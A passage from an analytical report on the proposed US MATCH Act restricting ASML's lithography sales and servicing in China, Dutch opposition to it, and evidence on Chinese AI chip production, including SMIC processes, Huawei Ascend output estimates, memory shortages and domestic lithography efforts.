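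The weak point of this argument is that nothing physically prevents China from copying the machines now. A government determined to build its own could take apart one of the 350 and let ASML maintain the rest. Taking a machine apart also doesn't teach a company how to manufacture its lenses or light source. And supporters of the ban see little value in dependence if the machines keep producing advanced chips.

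A licence requirement could partly accommodate both views. American officials could let ASML stay in factories that make older chips, where leaving would expose many machines to copying for little military benefit, and make it withdraw its engineers from the few plants that matter most. But officials would again have to judge what each factory makes, which a countrywide ban was meant to avoid.

### The Dutch campaign against the bill

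The Dutch government has its own controls on immersion machines and has shown no sign of dropping them, but it opposes further limits on ASML. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI, partly in the hope of persuading Congress that such limits were unnecessary. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington the same month to lobby against the bill.

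The lobbying became more public as the defence bill approached:

- On 26 November the lower house of the Dutch parliament called on Congress not to pass the bill "in this form", according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026). Sjoerdsma told members that it went "far, far too far" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all.
- The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December, as Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, reported.
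- On 4 December Jetten said that the cabinet would send Congress a letter of its own, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).
- On 7 December Sjoerdsma was cutting short a visit to Qatar to spend two days in Washington.

Sjoerdsma's warning about a total loss of business goes somewhat beyond the bill's text. The bill names immersion machines, so ASML could presumably still sell dry ones to factories that aren't barred. But the version introduced in April would bar several of China's largest chipmakers from receiving almost anything, and ASML would struggle to sell new machines if it couldn't reliably service them.

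The charge that the bill is disproportionate is stronger against that first version, which would have stopped repairs at factories with no part in advanced chipmaking, than against a licence requirement. The Dutch objection to American jurisdiction applies equally to both. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country sets its own export rules and that "extraterritorial measures" are "unacceptable between partners". Sjoerdsma has also said that the Netherlands "decides its own export control policy".

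### Who may decide on a Dutch export

Two factual questions and one about authority are central to this dispute. The first is whether lithography is what limits China's output of AI chips. If something else does, even a complete ban would achieve little. The second is whether a cutoff would speed up or delay China's development of its own lithography machines. The third is who has the authority to decide on a Dutch export, which the US and Dutch governments could disagree about even if they agreed on all the facts.

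American leverage over ASML comes from the parts, technology and people that the company draws from the United States. In 2019 officials could threaten to withhold the laser made by ASML's subsidiary Cymer, but they had no legal power over the finished machine. The bill would give the Commerce Department several ways to obtain it:

- **American content.** US law would apply to a machine with any controlled American content at all, because the bill sets the de minimis threshold at zero.
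- **American technology.** It would also apply to a machine made with American software or technology, even if none of its parts came from the United States. This is an extension of what American law calls the Foreign Direct Product Rule.
- **Chips inside the machine.** A machine would fall under US law if it contained a chip that someone had presumably designed or made with American technology, software or equipment.
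- **Conditions on parts.** The department could leave the machine itself alone and supply American components only on condition that the finished product did not go to China.

The provision on chips is by far the broadest, since a modern lithography machine contains many chips and few chips anywhere are made without American tools or design software. ASML could not escape it by replacing its American parts with European ones. The provision on parts is probably the easiest to enforce, because the components ship from the United States, where American officials can stop them.

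The House substitute would restrict servicing through an existing ban on dealing in goods known to be involved in an export violation. It would also have the Commerce Department write to the heads of foreign toolmakers, setting out their obligations and the penalties for ignoring them. ASML has a large American business and American staff, so it could hardly disregard such a letter even if the Dutch government told it the sale was lawful.

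Washington's leverage is limited because TSMC needs ASML's machines to make Nvidia's chips. Withholding Cymer's lasers from ASML for long would therefore cut off American companies as well as Chinese ones. The threat is credible mainly because ASML would probably comply before Washington had to carry it out.

The Dutch government would keep its legal power to grant or refuse a Dutch licence, but ASML would have to satisfy the US government too, so the stricter of the two would determine whether a machine left Veldhoven. The bill's supporters can reply that a country is entitled to set conditions on the use of its own technology, and that allies can avoid American jurisdiction by adopting equivalent controls.

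The Dutch accepted a version of that bargain in September 2024, when they took over licensing of the 1970i and 1980i and regained the power to approve sales as well as refuse them. Under the MATCH Act they would regain little more than the power to refuse, because the House substitute treats lenient licensing as a reason to reimpose American controls. Sjoerdsma has said the Netherlands "cannot accept this law coming into effect", but the cabinet is also preparing for it to pass and working with Brussels on the grounds that it would affect the whole EU.

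## Effects on Chinese AI chip production

China makes advanced AI chips without EUV, and in 2026 a memory shortage limits output more than lithography does. The lack of EUV mainly makes each chip weaker and more expensive. China's own advanced lithography machines are probably still years from volume production, and it is hard to tell how much the American campaign has sped up their development.

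### What SMIC has made without EUV

SMIC had published no roadmap for its advanced processes. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* says this made physical analysis an important source of evidence. Analysts buy a Huawei phone, cut through its processor and measure the transistors and wiring under an electron microscope.

In 2023, the Kirin 9000S became the first Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's 7-nanometre-class technology. Its process, called N+2, is reportedly a close copy of TSMC's 7-nanometre process, according to Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. The teardown in TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) established that the Kirin 9030 uses the next process, N+3.

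*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compares the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process that does use EUV. SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre and TSMC about 108 million. SMIC's finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, against about 40 nm on N6. But SMIC needs more steps to make them, because it has to divide the pitch of the lines by four, while TSMC halves it.

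N6 is several generations old. The process TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips has about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, twice SMIC's figure, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The gap in energy use is wider. Ahmad and Wagner report that Apple's low-power processor core is 20 percent faster than the Kirin's best core and draws 1 watt, compared with the Kirin core's 4.5 watts. Some of that difference comes from Huawei's designs rather than from lithography.

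Huawei's newest phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, gets its extra transistor density from stacking two pieces of silicon. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports Huawei's claim of 55 percent more transistors per square millimetre on the same process. Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Photographs in IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) show the two layers, and one analyst infers from them that SMIC's most advanced process is still N+3. Huawei doesn't plan to stack its AI processors this way until 2030.

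SMIC can probably make somewhat denser chips without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 process could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as the 5-nanometre process TSMC introduced in 2020. They argue that each step needed to reach that density is plausible by itself, but that together the steps would make N+4 harder, slower and more expensive to develop than N+3 was.

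A teardown can prove that SMIC made a particular chip and show how, but it can't show how many others SMIC had to throw away. That matters more for AI chips than for phones because their dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, are much larger. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of good dies is roughly:

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone die with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of only 12 percent. The same formula gives about 18 percent for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, and about 35 percent for the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield. These estimates all depend on the assumed 70 percent, and SMIC's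 actual yield is not public.

### How many Ascend chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four, partly because some are of dies and others of finished chips. A 910C or a 950 contains two computing dies, so the number of dies can be double the number of finished chips.

The lowest figure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the US Commerce Department. He told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Reuters. 3DTested reported a JP Morgan forecast from the same year that covered only dies from Chinese factories. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* relayed a Bloomberg report on Huawei's own plans, which was based on people familiar with them.

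| Type of estimate | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official testimony, June 2025 | Ascend chips | 200,000 or fewer | – |
| Bank forecast, 2025 | Large dies from Chinese factories | 600,000–650,000 | 800,000–850,000 |
| Reported company plans, September 2025 | Dies for all Ascend models | – | up to 1.6 million |
| Model based on memory supply, 2026 | Finished Ascend chips | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

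The last row is from Epoch AI, which worked out how many chips Huawei's memory supplies could support in 2026:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, a version of the Ascend 950 that uses slower memory
- 430,000 of the older 910C, with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory
- 240,000 of the 950DT, a version with faster memory, from Chinese suppliers
- 80,000 more of the 950DT, with smuggled memory.

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. But the two aren't fully independent, because the largest item in the model also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The smuggling figures are less certain, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors. It calls them highly speculative.

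Kessler's testimony may have drawn on nonpublic intelligence, but he gave no method that outsiders could check, and he had an interest in showing that the controls worked. One possible reason his estimate differs from Epoch AI's is that Epoch AI counts chips Huawei assembled from foreign-made dies, which an estimate of Chinese manufacturing capacity might leave out.

Nvidia is far ahead on any of these figures. Epoch AI expects it to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, and compares the two companies by converting their output into equivalent numbers of H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei would produce 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4 percent as much computing power. Even at the extremes of the estimate's range most favorable to Huawei, the share would be only 6 percent. The comparison uses the chips' speeds on paper, which probably overstates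 Huawei's share because its software is less mature.

### What the chips are doing

Satellite images offer a partial check on these numbers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the site's roofs, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and worked out which Ascend chips Huawei was selling when each building opened.

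The 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2 if the figure for that site is right. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents for early 2028. Because the chips can't be seen from above, the estimate takes their type from Epoch AI's own sales figures, so it is not an independent count of production. The ratio also compares single sites, so China could have more computing power than it suggests if its chips are spread over many smaller data centres.

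The Ascend 950 is too new to be included in the Horinger estimate, but it is in commercial use. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on these chips. In a two-hour sample, the model began answering after a median of 277 milliseconds and produced about 138 tokens (pieces of words) a second for each user. The test machines used the 950DT, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), and could reuse stored results for 97 percent of the input, which greatly reduces the computation needed.

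DeepSeek's figures show that Huawei's chips can serve a popular model at competitive speed, but not how many chips this took. Running a finished model is also easier than training one. Epoch AI writes that DeepSeek earlier failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) says DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs and predicts that it will rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

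### Memory, foreign dies and other limits

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. By then, Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026.

Huawei's product line and prices already reflect the memory shortage. The 950PR has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, so it is suited to processing a user's prompt but not to generating the reply. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that the 950DT's price rose 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than $37,000. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker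 yet had HBM in volume. If so, even Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips attributed to Chinese memory may be too high.

SMIC seems to have capacity to spare by comparison. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and would no longer be the bottleneck for Ascend chips. A rough calculation supports this. The two versions of the 950 would need about 2.1 million working dies in 2026. A wafer holds around 140 dies of that size, so if 35 percent of them work, Huawei would need about 3,500 wafers a month, or 6 percent of SMIC's forecast capacity. At a third of that yield, it would need less than a fifth of the capacity. That leaves a wide margin, though SMIC also has to make phone processors and other companies' AI chips.

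JP Morgan's lower forecast implies a tighter limit on factory output. The Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate contain as much silicon as 1.2 million of the large dies JP Morgan counts, but the bank expected at most 850,000 in 2026. Turning a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip also takes about eight months at SMIC, compared with three months for a similar process at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware. The longer production time delays any increase in output, but it doesn't reduce the number of wafers a factory can finish each month once its production lines are full.

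Much of Huawei's AI chip output up to 2025 used dies from TSMC instead of SMIC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. A teardown of Huawei's 910C chip found TSMC dies and Korean memory. Production figures for 2025 therefore overstate what China could make by itself, and part of the growth expected in 2026 has to replace foreign dies.

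American rules also restrict many of the machines that deposit and etch thin films, and multiple patterning uses these machines heavily. When SMIC's yield is poor, the cause could be its lack of EUV machines, worse access to these other tools, or less experience than TSMC has, and published evidence doesn't distinguish among these causes.

The lack of EUV has a clearer effect on the quality of each chip, but it only partly explains why Chinese chips are slower. On paper, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950. A twofold difference in transistor density cannot account for that gap, and Epoch AI also points to differences in die area, design, clock speed and power limits.

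Lithography is likely to matter more as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI compared Nvidia with what Huawei could make using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in memory to fall to 11 times by 2028, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte to rise to 9 times because its chips improve faster than Huawei's.

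A shortage of lithography machines could also limit AI chip production by reducing the supply of DRAM, the type of memory these chips use. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, uses DUV machines, and analysts expect it to triple its production capacity by 2030. The MATCH Act would bar CXMT from buying immersion DUV machines, which could reduce the number of AI chips China makes even if SMIC had all the machines it needed.

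Huawei's stocks of parts would show whether memory or SMIC's processor output is the main limit at a given time, because the scarcer part would run out while the other piled up. Those figures are secret, but Ascend production in 2027 and 2028 would offer public evidence. If Chinese HBM production grows as forecast and Ascend production doesn't grow with it, the problem is probably at SMIC or in packaging.

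### The missing comparison

The teardowns, production estimates and testimony all describe Chinese chip production without EUV machines, so they do not show how many AI chips China would have made with them.

The closest available evidence doesn't isolate what SMIC lost when its EUV order failed. Ahmad and Wagner's comparison of SMIC with TSMC's N6 shows how much complexity extra patterning adds, but TSMC also has more experience and unrestricted access to every other tool. In 2020 Huawei sold a phone chip made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which uses EUV, and in 2023 it sold one made on SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process. But that step back reflects Huawei's loss of access to TSMC as a manufacturer in late 2020.

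It is also unclear how well SMIC would have used EUV machines. Samsung has had them for years and still trails TSMC. SMIC ordered one in 2018, which would have helped it develop a process but not make chips in large numbers. If it had bought dozens and learned to run them well, it could probably have made denser chips with fewer steps and less waste. Memory supply would still have limited how many of those chips Huawei could turn into finished AI chips in 2026.

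### China's own lithography machines

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and could generate EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

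Making the light is an early step. The machine must then focus it with extremely accurate mirrors, print a usable pattern and line up each layer with the one below. A production machine has to do this on more than a hundred wafers an hour, with few breakdowns, and the manufacturer must be able to build more machines. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but its customers sold no chips made with EUV until 2019. China can move faster because it knows which approach works and can study existing machines. It still has to develop suppliers for the optics, which ASML gets from the German company Zeiss.

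Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei's roadmap hints at similar timing. It shows a jump in chip density in 2031, which Ahmad and Wagner say could come from a third layer of transistors, some use of EUV, or pushing DUV further.

Immersion DUV machines are easier for China to build than EUV machines, and they matter more to the dispute over the MATCH Act. In September 2024 China's industry ministry listed a domestic machine with 193 nm light, a resolution of 65 nm and an overlay of 8 nm. The resolution suggests a dry machine, and the overlay is more than three times the 2.40 nm threshold for Dutch and American controls. A year later the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. Factory testing is a later stage than a laboratory prototype, but it doesn't show that the machine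 can stay accurate through months of production. Neither report gave a firm date for making advanced chips in volume.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese machines

China's lithography programme is older than the American campaign, so China would have tried to build its own lithography machines anyway. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the country's main company in the field, dates from 2002, and a 2006 national science plan made chipmaking equipment a priority.

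The effort intensified at about the time the controls began. Reuters described the EUV prototype as the result of a six-year government drive, which puts its start in 2019, the year ASML's licence expired. China also began recruiting chip experts from abroad more aggressively that year. But Washington also put Huawei, which has a central role in the EUV project, on a trade blacklist in 2019. Losing TSMC as a supplier may have given Huawei a stronger reason to build a Chinese supply chain than SMIC's loss of a single machine did.

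Evidence from other chip technologies is mixed. Huawei lost access to Western chip-design software and now designs its processors with Chinese tools. Ahmad and Wagner say the restrictions forced Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities to develop their own, which fits ASML's argument. But most machines for bonding one die to another are not under export controls, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura still introduced one in March 2026, while Chinese customers were buying more from the Dutch supplier Besi. China evidently builds substitutes even for machines it can still import, though fear of future controls could be part of the reason.

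The best test of ASML's claim that a cutoff would speed up the development of Chinese machines would be what Chinese chipmakers buy when they have a choice. If SMIC orders domestic immersion machines in large numbers while it can still get ASML's, the Chinese programme doesn't need a ban to succeed. If it orders them only after a ban, and the machines then improve much faster than before, ASML will have been right. The MATCH Act would allow a comparison of the periods before and after, but the result would be hard to interpret because the bill would also cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts.
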